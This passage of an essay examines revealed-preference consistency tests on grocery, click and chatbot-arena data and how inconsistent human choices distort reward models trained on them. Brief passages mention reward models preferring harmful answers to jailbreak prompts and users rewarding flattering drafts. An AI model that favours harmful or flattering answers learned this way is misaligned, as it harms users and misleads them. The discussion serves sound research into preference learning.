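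The test is also very strict about noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. This small sample gives a rough idea of how repeatable such judgements are. If we ignore ties and treat all the pairs alike, 68 percent is the agreement we would expect from people who pick their usual favorite 80 percent of the time. Such a person would make the same choice eight times in a row only about 17 percent of the time, so they would usually fail our test despite having a clear and lasting preference.

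Grouping creates another kind of false violation because it treats different short answers as the same option. For example, the user may have chosen a long answer while debugging because the short one was wrong. Recording correctness would fix this, but it would also create more options, each appearing on fewer menus. Lee faced the same tradeoff and had to use very coarse prompt types, such as the language of the prompt, to get repeated votes within each type.

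The tester should also decide which contexts matter before looking at the choices. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) defines groups of consumers whose pooled purchases satisfy GARP, which is a reasonable way to study how people differ. But an analyst can always sort one user's choices into consistent groups, because a group containing a single choice can't contradict itself.

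Andrews, writing about tests of language models, suggests fixing a role or persona for each batch of questions and testing consistency within it. This works because an experimenter can ask as many questions as they like in the same role. It is harder to do with logs, which contain only the repetitions that users happened to produce.

### Quotas and credits as budgets

Budgets avoid part of this problem because they let researchers compare bundles even if nobody buys the same one twice. Some assistants impose something like a budget by limiting how many messages a user can send or by charging credits at a different rate for each model.

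Suppose a user gets 60 credits a week. In week 1, a message costs 3 credits with a large model and 1 with a small model, and the user sends 18 messages to the large model and 6 to the small one, written (18, 6). The company then changes the rates so that in week 2 a message costs 2 credits with either model, and the user sends (6, 24).

| | Cost of (18, 6) | Cost of (6, 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, rates (3, 1) | 60 (used) | 42 |
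| Week 2, rates (2, 2) | 48 | 60 (used) |

Each week, the user had enough credits to send the other week's messages and have some left over, so the choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.8. The user relied on the large model in week 1, when it was expensive, and mostly dropped it in week 2, when it was cheaper. Perhaps their problems were harder in week 1. Recording that difference would put the two weeks in different contexts and remove the contradiction, but it would again leave nothing to test.

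A test on these two weeks has little power anyway. The budget lines cross at 15 messages to each model, and even a user who picked a random point on each line would violate GARP with probability only 1/4 × 1/2, or one time in eight. More weeks would help, but only if the company kept changing the relative rates. Doubling both rates wouldn't help, because the new budget line would never cross the old one.

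A quota also has to constrain the user to count as a budget. If credits expire and someone ends the week with 20 left, they didn't want more messages, which breaks GARP's assumption that people always want more of something. If users can save credits or buy more, their true budget differs from the 60 credits in the log. Users also have to know the rates. Someone who hasn't noticed that the large model now takes fewer credits is choosing from a different budget than the tester assumes.

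Offering many models makes a GARP test weaker. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that if the number of observations stays fixed and relative prices keep varying, the share of possible behavior that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A violation requires spending to lean towards goods that were relatively cheap at another observation's prices, and with many goods, random spending is usually spread too evenly for that. In their simulations, which modelled price variation on grocery data and used ten observations, over 90 percent of random behavior passed with nine goods and 99.96 percent passed with 24.

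Grouping goods can restore some of the test's power here too. Crawford and Tian simulated a stricter theory, in which the 24 goods form six groups and people have separate preferences within each group. When they tested each group as well as the whole, the share of random behavior that passed fell to 7 percent. An assistant with two dozen models could be tested this way, but a failure might only mean that the tester had chosen the wrong groups.

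Even a successful test of this kind could show only that a user makes consistent trade-offs between large-model and small-model messages. That would be little evidence of which of two drafts the user would want.

### What people have tested so far

No one appears to have published a GARP or SARP test of individual users' logs from a deployed assistant. The closest studies pool votes from many users of Chatbot Arena, which people visit partly to compare models.

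These studies treat each AI model as an option, which is a form of grouping by attributes. They then test whether one score per model can explain the votes, as Bradley–Terry requires. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating C, where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

This requirement is stricter than having no cycles. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, A should beat C about 69 percent of the time. If A beat C only 60 percent of the time, that would violate the rule, even though the ranking A, B, C would still agree with every majority.

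In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) applied this test to 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing split the variation in the log-odds into a part that scores could explain and a cyclic part that no set of scores could. The cyclic part was 4.2 percent of the total, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true and only sampling noise caused departures from it. Noise alone would produce a share as large as 4.2 percent less than one time in a hundred, so the contradiction is probably real, but it is small.

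In a log of 1.8 million votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*) found that when two models are closely related, the higher-scoring one wins more often than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. For different versions of the same model, the log-odds were on average 1.37 times as large as predicted. The researchers labelled which models were related before looking at the votes, so they couldn't choose the groups to fit the result.

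Neither study shows that any individual is inconsistent. Suppose one user ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each user's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Xing notes that pooling across prompts and voters can create such cycles, and Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena data can't separate differences between voters from the effect of similarity within a single vote. Pooling can also hide contradictions, because if many users contradict themselves in different directions, their combined votes may still produce a consistent ranking.

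Splitting the votes more finely captures more context but reduces statistical power. Bakshi and colleagues allowed scores to vary across 20 topics in a newer set of votes, and the effect remained. But dividing Xing's votes into 20 topics would leave only about ten votes per topic for each pair of models, and those votes would still come from different people.

Many more revealed-preference tests study choices made by the language model itself. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5-Turbo divided 100 points between two goods in sets of 25 tasks with varying prices. Its choices were more consistent with GARP than those of human participants, but became much less consistent when the researchers stated prices in points per unit instead of units per point. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026)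 tests models' own comparisons for cycles. When models acted as judges on the *LFQA-HP-1M* dataset, cycles appeared in 4.7 percent of GPT-4o's judgements and 15.3 percent of Gemini 2.5's.

These experiments can have plenty of power because researchers can give a model the same menu as often as they like. But they test the assistant's choices, not the user's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recommends using them to diagnose a trained system and warns against taking a pass as evidence that the model has a stable utility function of the kind welfare economists care about. A pass is even weaker evidence about the people whose behavior trained the model, since a model can give consistent answers after learning from users who disagreed with one another.

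## What consistency tests have found in purchases, clicks and experiments

Researchers have tested the consistency of everyday choices mostly on grocery shopping. The most useful study for judging assistant logs is a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, who tested the same 1,055 people both on their supermarket purchases and in an experiment.

The purchases came from a supermarket chain in southern China. The researchers picked customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020, and treated each month's purchases as a single choice of how much of the two to buy. They had every customer's receipts, so they could calculate the average price each person faced each month instead of assuming that everyone faced the same prices.

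In the summer of 2021, these customers came to a nearby store for the experiment. In each of 22 rounds, they split 100 tokens between a red and a blue account. A token was worth more in one account than in the other, and the rates changed from round to round. Participants were equally likely to receive the money in either account, so putting every token in the account with the higher rate earned more on average but risked leaving them with nothing.

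| | Supermarket | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 24 | 22 |
| People with no GARP violations | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| Average CCEI | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Average CCEI of simulated random choosers | 0.847 | 0.635 |
| People distinguishable from random choosers (5% level) | 22.7% | 77.1% |

Most people violated GARP in both settings, but usually only slightly. By average CCEI, they were about equally consistent in the shop and in the experiment. The results in the last two rows are very different.

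### Telling shoppers apart from chance

Economists have never agreed on how high a CCEI must be to count as good evidence of consistent preferences. Most use a cutoff of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. Hal Varian, who mentioned 0.95, said his reasons were mainly sentimental. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) proposes a permutation test that sets a separate cutoff for each person.

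The test keeps each month's prices and total spending but shuffles the proportions in which the shopper bought the goods. Suppose someone bought twice as much meat as vegetables in March and equal amounts in July. One shuffle might give March the July proportions, with quantities adjusted to keep March's total spending the same. A computer repeats this thousands of times and calculates the CCEI each time. If the shopper chose proportions without regard to prices, the real CCEI should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. The shopper passes if at most 5 percent of the shuffles score at least as high as the real data, which rejects that hypothesis at the 5 percent level. In an example with nine purchases, the real CCEI was 0.984, and 2.49 percent of the 362,880 possible orderings scored at least as high, so the shopper passed.

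Only 23 percent of the supermarket customers passed, although their average CCEI was 0.946. How can both be true?

Part of the answer is that a shopper can't get a low CCEI unless relative prices vary a lot. Suppose the price of meat relative to vegetables is never more than 20 percent higher in one month than in another. Even the least consistent shopper possible, who buys only meat when it is expensive and only vegetables when meat is cheap, would have a CCEI of at least 1/√1.2, or about 0.91. Prices in the Chinese data must have varied more than that, because the simulated random shoppers averaged 0.847, but that is still a high score for choosing at random. In the experiment, where the rates varied much more, random choosers averaged only 0.635.

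Chen and colleagues conclude that the test had enough power because only 6 percent of the simulated supermarket scores were above 0.9. But each of those scores is an average of 100 simulated runs on one customer's budgets. Single runs vary more than averages, so random shoppers probably score above 0.9 more than 6 percent of the time.

The other part of the answer is habit. If a shopper buys nearly the same proportions every month, shuffling them changes very little, and the shuffled purchases will also have a high CCEI. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case of a person who always buys goods in a fixed ratio, such as two units of cereal to one of milk. This person's choices are perfectly consistent but can never pass the test, because every shuffle is identical to the real data. "Random" in this test means that a person's proportions don't depend on prices, which is true of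 some people with very stable tastes.

Many of the other 77 percent of customers may have shopped by habit, or responded to prices too weakly for 24 months of data to show it, so we can't conclude that they shopped erratically. In simulations by Cherchye and colleagues, the test detected 99 percent of roughly consistent shoppers from 20 purchases of two goods, but prices in the simulations could vary tenfold. A CCEI of 0.946 is therefore weak evidence of stable preferences in this shop. The evidence was weaker still for some other pairs of foods. For vegetables and fruit, only 9 percent of customers passed the test, when 5 percent would pass if everyone chose at random.

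### Two readings of the same groceries

Echenique and colleagues studied the supermarket purchases of 494 American households over two years, from 1991 to 1993. They grouped purchases into four-week periods and treated each brand as a separate good. Of these households, 396 violated GARP. For a typical violation, the money pump was about 6 percent of spending, or about $13 for a household that spent the average $213 a month. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) recalculated the index with a new method and got 5.9 percent.

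The researchers then asked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations. They had used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. They assumed that every household was rational and that the errors were about as large as the coupon discounts, and found that such errors could explain all the violations. When they assumed errors a fifth as large, only 5 percent of the violations looked too large to explain this way. They concluded that they could not reject rationality with these data, but noted that their test tends to reject it too rarely.

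Cherchye and colleagues applied their permutation test to the same households, starting from the opposite assumption, that households choose at random. The average CCEI was 0.950, but they could reject random choice for only 30 percent of households at the 5 percent level. In an experiment where people divided money between themselves and someone else, they could reject it for 82 percent of participants.

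For most of these households, then, two years of grocery records fit both stable preferences with slightly wrong prices and shopping that ignored prices altogether. A researcher who started by assuming either rational or random shopping would find no reason in these records to abandon that assumption.

The choice of random benchmark also matters. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that split their budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, compared with 396 real households. It is unclear whether people are really that much less consistent than chance.

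In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) studied the purchases of 977 Denver households over 24 months, at first sorting all packaged food and drink into three categories. About 31 percent of households made fully consistent choices. On average, the researchers had to discard comparisons worth 0.16 percent of a household's spending to make its choices consistent, compared with 0.45 percent for simulated random shoppers. The typical household was more consistent than 73 percent of its simulated counterparts, a fairly modest advantage.

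With 38 categories, the real households still needed 0.18 percent, but the random ones needed only 0.01 percent. As in Crawford and Tian's simulations, the random shoppers spread their spending too evenly to contradict themselves often, whereas real households bought from only about eight of the 38 categories in a month. When the researchers instead drew the simulated shoppers' budget shares from those of real households, the real households were again more consistent than the simulated ones.

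A test of assistant users would need similar care in choosing a benchmark. If a service offers two dozen models and most people use two, a simulated user who spreads messages evenly across all the models would be a poor comparison.

Dean and Martin also pooled the choices of 30 people who were all single, employed and under 40. Making each person's choices consistent required discarding an average of only 0.11 percent of their spending. When the 30 were treated as one shopper, the figure rose to almost 12 percent, which was worse than the 8 percent for pooled random shoppers. No single set of preferences came close to explaining all 30 people's choices, despite their similar age and circumstances, so one reward model trained on many users' choices may also fit them poorly.

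Comparing people two at a time can miss differences in their preferences. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* applied GARP, a test of whether a single set of preferences could explain a set of purchases, to pairs of households from the data used by Echenique and colleagues. Almost every pair passed, but sorting all 480 households that had demographic records into consistent groups revealed much more variety.

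### Is consistency a trait that people carry around?

If some people are better at choosing consistently, a developer might give their feedback more weight. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014). In its experiment, which was much like the one in the Chinese supermarkets, people made 25 decisions about splitting tokens between two accounts. Slides by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, give an average CCEI of 0.881 for 1,182 participants. Half scored 0.930 or more, but a tenth scored 0.676 or less.

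People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for indicators of people's circumstances, preferences and beliefs. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the scores reflect something that matters outside the experiment.

People who split tokens more consistently in an experiment don't seem to buy food more consistently at the supermarket. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.011 between people's CCEI scores in the two settings, and the other three consistency indices gave much the same result.

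The near-zero result may have arisen because gambling and groceries call for different skills. To check, the researchers gave another 302 customers three tasks on a screen: the token task, one about sharing money with another customer, and one about spending a fixed sum on ham and tomatoes. Correlations between the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. The token and food scores correlated at 0.31, so the subject of the decision can't fully explain the near-zero result, and the setting probably matters too.

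People may also have used the same shortcuts from one task to the next. Among those who tended to pick options near the middle in the token task, 45 percent did the same when sharing money, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Someone who always picks the middle can look very consistent without having thought about the options. Results from testing users with a neat series of side-by-side comparisons may therefore not apply to their ordinary work.

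Shoppers' consistency scores in the supermarket data were only weakly related across foods and over time. The researchers compared scores for one pair of foods, such as snacks and meat, with scores for another, such as vegetables and fruit, and found correlations between −0.05 and 0.17. For 938 people with four years of records, they compared scores from two of the years with scores from the other two and found correlations between 0.11 and 0.19.

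Scores this unreliable can't correlate strongly with anything. If the supermarket score's reliability is 0.15 and the experimental score's is 0.41, a rough calculation puts the expected correlation at only √(0.15 × 0.41), or about 0.25, even if the underlying traits are identical. With 1,055 people, the margin of error is about ±0.06, so the observed correlation of −0.011 is good evidence against a strong link but doesn't rule out a weak one.

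Stronger assumptions about preferences can make consistency tests more informative, but only if the assumptions are true. When Chen and colleagues also required that people want more of both meat and vegetables as their spending rises, the correlations between scores over time increased to between 0.45 and 0.50. Cherchye and colleagues tested for a narrower class of utility functions, in which money left over for other things has a constant value, and could then tell 39 percent of the American households from random choosers instead of 30 percent.

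Which groups are more consistent also varies between settings. In a 2011 version of their paper, Choi and colleagues reported higher scores for people who were richer, more educated, younger or male. In the Chinese shops, neither income nor education predicted consistency, but shopping more often did. Dean and Martin found a relationship with income that disappeared once they adjusted for the power of each household's test. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that such correlations can change sign when researchers measure violations in dollars instead of percentages, though this is less of a problem with experimental data. A developer who used consistency scores to weight feedback might therefore favor some groups of users for reasons mostly unrelated to how well they know what they want.

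### Have tastes changed?

Consistency tests can also look for preferences that don't persist, but whether they catch a change in taste depends on what happens to prices.

Take the shopper who bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), and suppose that the first good is ice cream and the two purchases took place in winter and summer. The shopper bought more ice cream in summer although it cost more, which gives a violation and a CCEI of 0.80. Now swap the prices, so that ice cream is cheap in summer, and leave the purchases alone:

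| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, prices (2, 1) | 8 (bought) | 10 |
| Summer, prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 (bought) |

Neither bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so the choices pass the consistency test. They look like an ordinary response to a price cut, even if the shopper started liking ice cream more in June.

Echenique and colleagues looked for seasonal changes in taste by comparing ice cream with all other food. Contradictions between summer and winter had an average money pump of 1.5 percent, compared with 2.2 percent between winter and spring. They found no sign of seasonal tastes, and interpreted the small violations in their data as support for stable preferences. But they also noted that shops tend to cut grocery prices when demand peaks, which could hide a seasonal change in taste.

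A similar problem could arise with an assistant if a company cut the price of its large model just as users started to prefer it for other reasons. Their choices would look like a sensible response to the lower price, and a GARP test wouldn't detect the change in their preferences.

Chen and colleagues compared seasons more carefully. They calculated each customer's CCEI for each of two seasons and for both together, then measured how far the combined score fell below the lower of the separate ones. Some fall is likely even if tastes stay the same, because more purchases give more chances for a contradiction. To estimate that fall, they randomly split the same purchases into two groups 100 times and took the average. A larger fall for the real seasons suggests that the customer's tastes changed.

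For spring and autumn, the drop was 0.012, against 0.009 for random splits. The difference was small but statistically significant, as was the difference for spring and winter. A separate estimate of tastes suggested that people leaned more towards vegetables in spring, perhaps because vegetables are freshest then or because people resolve to eat better after the Chinese New Year. The researchers also found differences between purchases at mealtimes and other times, and between discounted and full-price purchases.

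The difference between 2019 and 2020 was not significant, with a fall of 0.021 compared with 0.019 for random splits. This is mild evidence that tastes persisted, but the test had so little power that it could easily have missed a moderate change.

Preferences can also shift much faster. In the token experiment, the average CCEI rose from 0.967 in the first 11 rounds to 0.981 in the last 11, and the same method indicated that people's preferences differed between the two halves. Participants may have been working out what they wanted as they got used to an unfamiliar task. New users of an assistant may do the same, so their early choices might predict their later ones poorly.

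Unlike supermarkets, AI developers can use the simplest test of persistence, which is to ask people the same question twice. When the ten people mentioned earlier compared the same pairs of AI answers three days apart, they made the same choice 68 percent of the time. This figure alone doesn't show that anyone's taste changed, because people might disagree with themselves just as often after five minutes. A better study would test both intervals. If agreement were, for example, 80 percent after five minutes and 68 percent after three days, the gap would be evidence of change over time, and the rest of the disagreement would probably be noise. Comparing real seasons with random splits separates change from noise in the same way.

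### Click logs

Click data resemble an assistant's logs more closely than grocery purchases do, because people usually click on options that have no prices. The largest comparison here is *Predicting Customer Spend and Engagement*, part of the documentation for the software project PrefGraph. It covers 11 datasets of purchases and clicks, from Amazon orders to news articles.

Most of the click histories are too short and have too few repeats for a serious consistency test. In Microsoft's news data, the median user has four usable observations, and the documentation gives a repeat rate of 1 percent. For the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the median is five observations and the repeat rate is 2 percent. People can hardly contradict themselves if the same options never come back, which is also a problem with freshly generated AI answers. Grocery reorders on Instacart are much better suited to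 testing, with a median of 16 observations and a repeat rate of 57 percent, because people keep buying the same things.

The menus are often guesses, too. For Taobao, the developers assumed that a menu was everything the user viewed in a session, and that a session ended after 30 minutes of inactivity. For Instacart, they used the products a customer had bought from the same aisle in the last three orders. The Norwegian classifieds site FINN is an exception because it records the list of up to 25 items it showed each user and which one the user clicked.

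PrefGraph's developers then tested whether consistency helps predict what people do next. They started with a model that used 13 ordinary facts about each user, such as total spending and time since the last purchase. They then added 42 measures derived from revealed preference, including the CCEI, the money pump and how often a user's choices formed a consistent order. They reported a clear improvement on one of 32 prediction targets.

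That target was whether an Amazon customer's average spending would fall by more than half. Accuracy here is usually measured as the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen customer whose spending fell this much than to one whose spending didn't. The extra measures raised it from 0.776 to 0.789. That gain is smaller than the variation of about 0.020 in the original model's accuracy between the five parts of the data used for testing, so "clear" seems too strong. With 32 targets, we would also expect one or two to look promising by luck at the usual 5 percent level. On the same task with grocery data, the extra measures lowered accuracy from 0.730 to 0.706. The developers also report that gains of 1 to 20 percent in an earlier test disappeared when they repeated it more carefully.

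The FINN result is the most relevant to persistence, because one target there was whether a user's clicks would become more scattered over time. The model scored 0.958 with and without the consistency measures. The 13 ordinary facts already include how concentrated a user's past choices were, which may be why the consistency measures didn't improve the score.

Despite these results, the users may have had stable preferences. Someone with stable tastes can still spend less after losing a job, and a consistency score wouldn't help to predict that. The scores may also be mostly noise, because the histories are short and the developers had to reconstruct many of the menus. Still, these results offer little evidence that a typical click log can be used to pick out reliable users.

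## What an inconsistency says about preferences and does to a learned reward

Consistency scores are hard to use partly because people contradict themselves for very different reasons. Suppose a programmer keeps a short draft over a long one on Monday, then keeps the long one over the short one on Thursday. At least six things could explain the switch:

| Cause | What happened on Thursday | Does it count against stable preferences? |
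|---|---|---|
| Slip | The programmer clicked the wrong draft | No |
| Changed need | They were writing a tutorial instead of fixing a bug | No, if they would choose the same way for the next tutorial |
| Changed taste | They had come to like fuller explanations | Yes, the preference didn't persist |
| Unrecorded context | The long draft was on the left this time | Yes, if the layout swayed them |
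| Shared account | A colleague was using the account | No, but the account has no single preference to learn |
| Temptation | The long draft flattered them, and they regretted keeping it | Depends on which of their wishes we count |

A choice that depends on unrecorded context can still reflect a stable preference. Erna, the dinner guest who wouldn't take the last apple, had a good reason to care what else was in the basket. Few people would say there is a good reason to care which side of the screen an option appears on.

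Temptation is the hardest case. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a common model of it called hyperbolic discounting, which might, for example, divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money feels like $55. When the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they feel like $3.23 and $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. But on day 30 they change their mind and take the $100. Their choices conflict even though the discounting rule stayed the same. These choices are consistent both with a stable preference for waiting that the person sometimes fails to act on and with wanting different things at different times.

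With enough repeated choices, an analyst could separate some of these causes. Slips should be scattered through the log, while a changed taste should shift the user's choices consistently after some date. But logs rarely contain that many repeats.

### Consistent mistakes

The user who picked flattering answers for years chose consistently, but didn't get what they would have wanted on reflection. Evans and colleagues give the similar example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. False beliefs can also produce consistent mistakes. If a programmer wrongly believes that a date library handles leap years, and always picks drafts that use it, a reward model trained on those choices will favor the library.

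More data of the same kind won't help. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point out that a larger dataset reduces random sampling error but not errors from a self-selected sample or a missing variable. A million choices by programmers who share the false belief about leap years would only make a developer more confident in the wrong library.

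Rodemann and colleagues conclude that developers should be wary of training on observed behavior and should rely more on explicit principles. They argue that people are reasonably good at defining rational axioms but rather bad at following them. That may be true, but axioms alone don't determine what someone prefers. Transitivity, for example, allows every possible ranking of three drafts, so the developer still has to learn from the programmer which draft is best.

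### One score for three rankings

A developer might train a reward model on choices that do conflict. For example, the three-way cycle from the discussion of Arena votes can also arise when three users rank answers to the same prompt. If their rankings, from best to worst, are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds of two to one correspond to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. Together, these gaps would require A to score about 2.08 more than itself, which is impossible.

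Since no scores can do this, training finds the closest fit. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the closest fit gives all three answers the same score. Equal scores predict that each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. A actually wins two thirds of its comparisons with B, which pushes its score up, but only one third of its comparisons with C, which pushes its score down by the same amount. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way, so no score moves.

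Equal scores would also be the right result for three users who didn't care which answer they got. Here every user has a definite favorite, but the scores don't show it. Training an assistant on these scores therefore doesn't favor any of these answers over the others.

The tie also depends on how often each pair comes up. Suppose the log contains ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, while the users' preferences stay the same. The best-fitting scores now put A first, C in the middle and B last, with gaps of about 0.29. This ranks A above C, although two thirds of users prefer C to A. In a log of ordinary use, the frequency of each comparison depends on which answers the assistant happened to produce, so those answers can affect the ranking.

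The three rankings could also come from one person doing three kinds of task. If the prompt doesn't show which task it is, the calculation is the same.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of this problem in terms of "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include who is choosing, the date, the rater's goal, and random errors of judgement. The term covers every cause in the table above. These causes imply different things about the user, but a standard reward model averages over all of them in the same way.

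They prove that this average follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives, and Bradley–Terry training ranks answers from the highest count to the lowest. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three users rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Sixty percent of users prefer A to B, and the same share prefer A to C, so A's average is 0.6. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so B's average is 0.7 and it gets the higher score. The fitted scores predict that users prefer B to A about 58 percent of the time, when only 40 percent do. If the developer removed C from the data, the trained model would rank A above B, even though no user's preference between them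 had changed.

Borda counts also don't reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on students' feedback. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

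Suppose 80 percent of students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other 20 percent, who are poorer, gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2. If the poorer students gained only 1 unit, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.6. The students' comparisons would be the same in both cases, with 80 percent against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has.

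Random slips are much less harmful. If every answer's utility to the user varies randomly in the same way and independently of the other answers, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility under mild conditions. A developer can therefore tolerate many contradictions from this kind of noise, while a smaller number could do more damage if they came from poorer students whose income isn't among the model's inputs.

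Pooled comparisons can also hide how users disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training on preferences, cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences in a varied group. For example, suppose half the users in one group rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, but the natural compromise is the answer nobody ranks last, which is B in the first group and A in the second. A developer can't tell from pooled votes on pairs which group they have, but could by asking each user to rank all three answers.

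Real reward models face a further problem because they have to score new answers from features they share with old ones. Rawat sets out a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when scores are a weighted sum of such features, Bradley–Terry training can rank one answer below another even though every user prefers the first. The Borda count would never do this, so the error comes from having to share features between answers.

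Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to detect hidden context. They trained reward models that give each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single one. They used data from Anthropic, whose raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When the researchers combined the two sets without labelling which criterion applied to each pair, the answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 percent for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone.

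They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. One of the new models did so for 32 percent when the researchers judged each answer by the average of its spread. When they used the bottom of the spread instead, the figure fell to 13 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness.

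This is a useful warning system, although it doesn't identify the cause. Slips, changing needs and disagreements between users would all widen the spread.

### Does Bradley–Terry demand more than GARP?

Rawat describes the Bradley–Terry assumption as "strictly stronger than GARP" and cites Raheja and Pochhi for this, but their survey doesn't mention GARP. They note that Bradley–Terry assumes preferences are transitive and depend only on differences in score, and that real preferences violate both assumptions.

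The claim is true of choice probabilities but not of individual choices. Suppose someone chooses exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three drafts. If they compare each pair once and ties aren't allowed, there is a 13 percent chance their choices form a cycle. So a person can fit Bradley–Terry perfectly and still fail a consistency test.

Conversely, someone who follows a strict ranking every time will pass any consistency test, but a Bradley–Terry model with finite scores can't match those choices exactly because it always gives the lower-ranked option some chance of being chosen.

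Bradley–Terry is more restrictive when we ask the same person many times and look at how often they choose each draft. It rules out cycles among their usual choices and imposes the stricter log-odds rule that Xing tested on Arena votes. A developer therefore shouldn't accept or reject Bradley–Terry based on whether a user contradicted themselves even once.

### Keeping the rankings that no choice contradicts

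A developer could leave contradictions unresolved instead of averaging over them. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to do this in 2009. In their approach, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the other options or how the choice is presented.

Suppose a programmer picks a short draft when debugging and a long one when studying, but never picks a broken draft when a working one is available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the short and long drafts above the broken one but doesn't rank them against each other. A reward model that isn't given the task would still rank the short and long drafts against each other, based on how often the programmer debugs. If we applied the rule to the three users above as though they were one person, it would rank none of the options above another, which seems more accurate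 than declaring a three-way tie.

However, the rule is very sensitive to slips. If a programmer accidentally picks the worse of two drafts once in every 100 choices, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one slip in 200 choices will erase the ranking. But when the answers are freshly generated, no pair comes up twice, so nothing contradicts any choice and the rule keeps them all, including the slips.

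It also keeps consistent mistakes, such as the programmer's trust in the date library. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices a person made while misunderstanding the options. But the analyst needs evidence of the misunderstanding, which the choices alone may not provide.

### Can behavior reveal a bias?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone can never provide it. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a programmer always keeps the shorter of two drafts. Here are three explanations that fit:

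- The programmer wants short drafts and chooses well.
- The programmer wants long drafts and always chooses the worse option by mistake.
- The programmer doesn't care about drafts and keeps the shorter one out of habit.

These explanations predict exactly the same log, however long it gets. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical". Someone who only wants to predict the next click doesn't need to know which is right, but someone building an assistant does, because in the second case the programmer would be better off with long drafts.

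Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the second explanation for being needlessly complicated, even though most of us would find it absurd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning "wants short drafts and chooses well" into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the wants and one for the planner, so the two explanations are about equally simple. A realistic account of a person, which describes their goals and their many biases separately, is probably more complicated than one in which they want to do whatever they do, so preferring simple explanations would lead us to the wrong ones.

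This step in the argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is very short. But even without relying on simplicity, an observer needs some assumption about how people make mistakes to infer what they want, and can't get that assumption from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that we already share many such assumptions.

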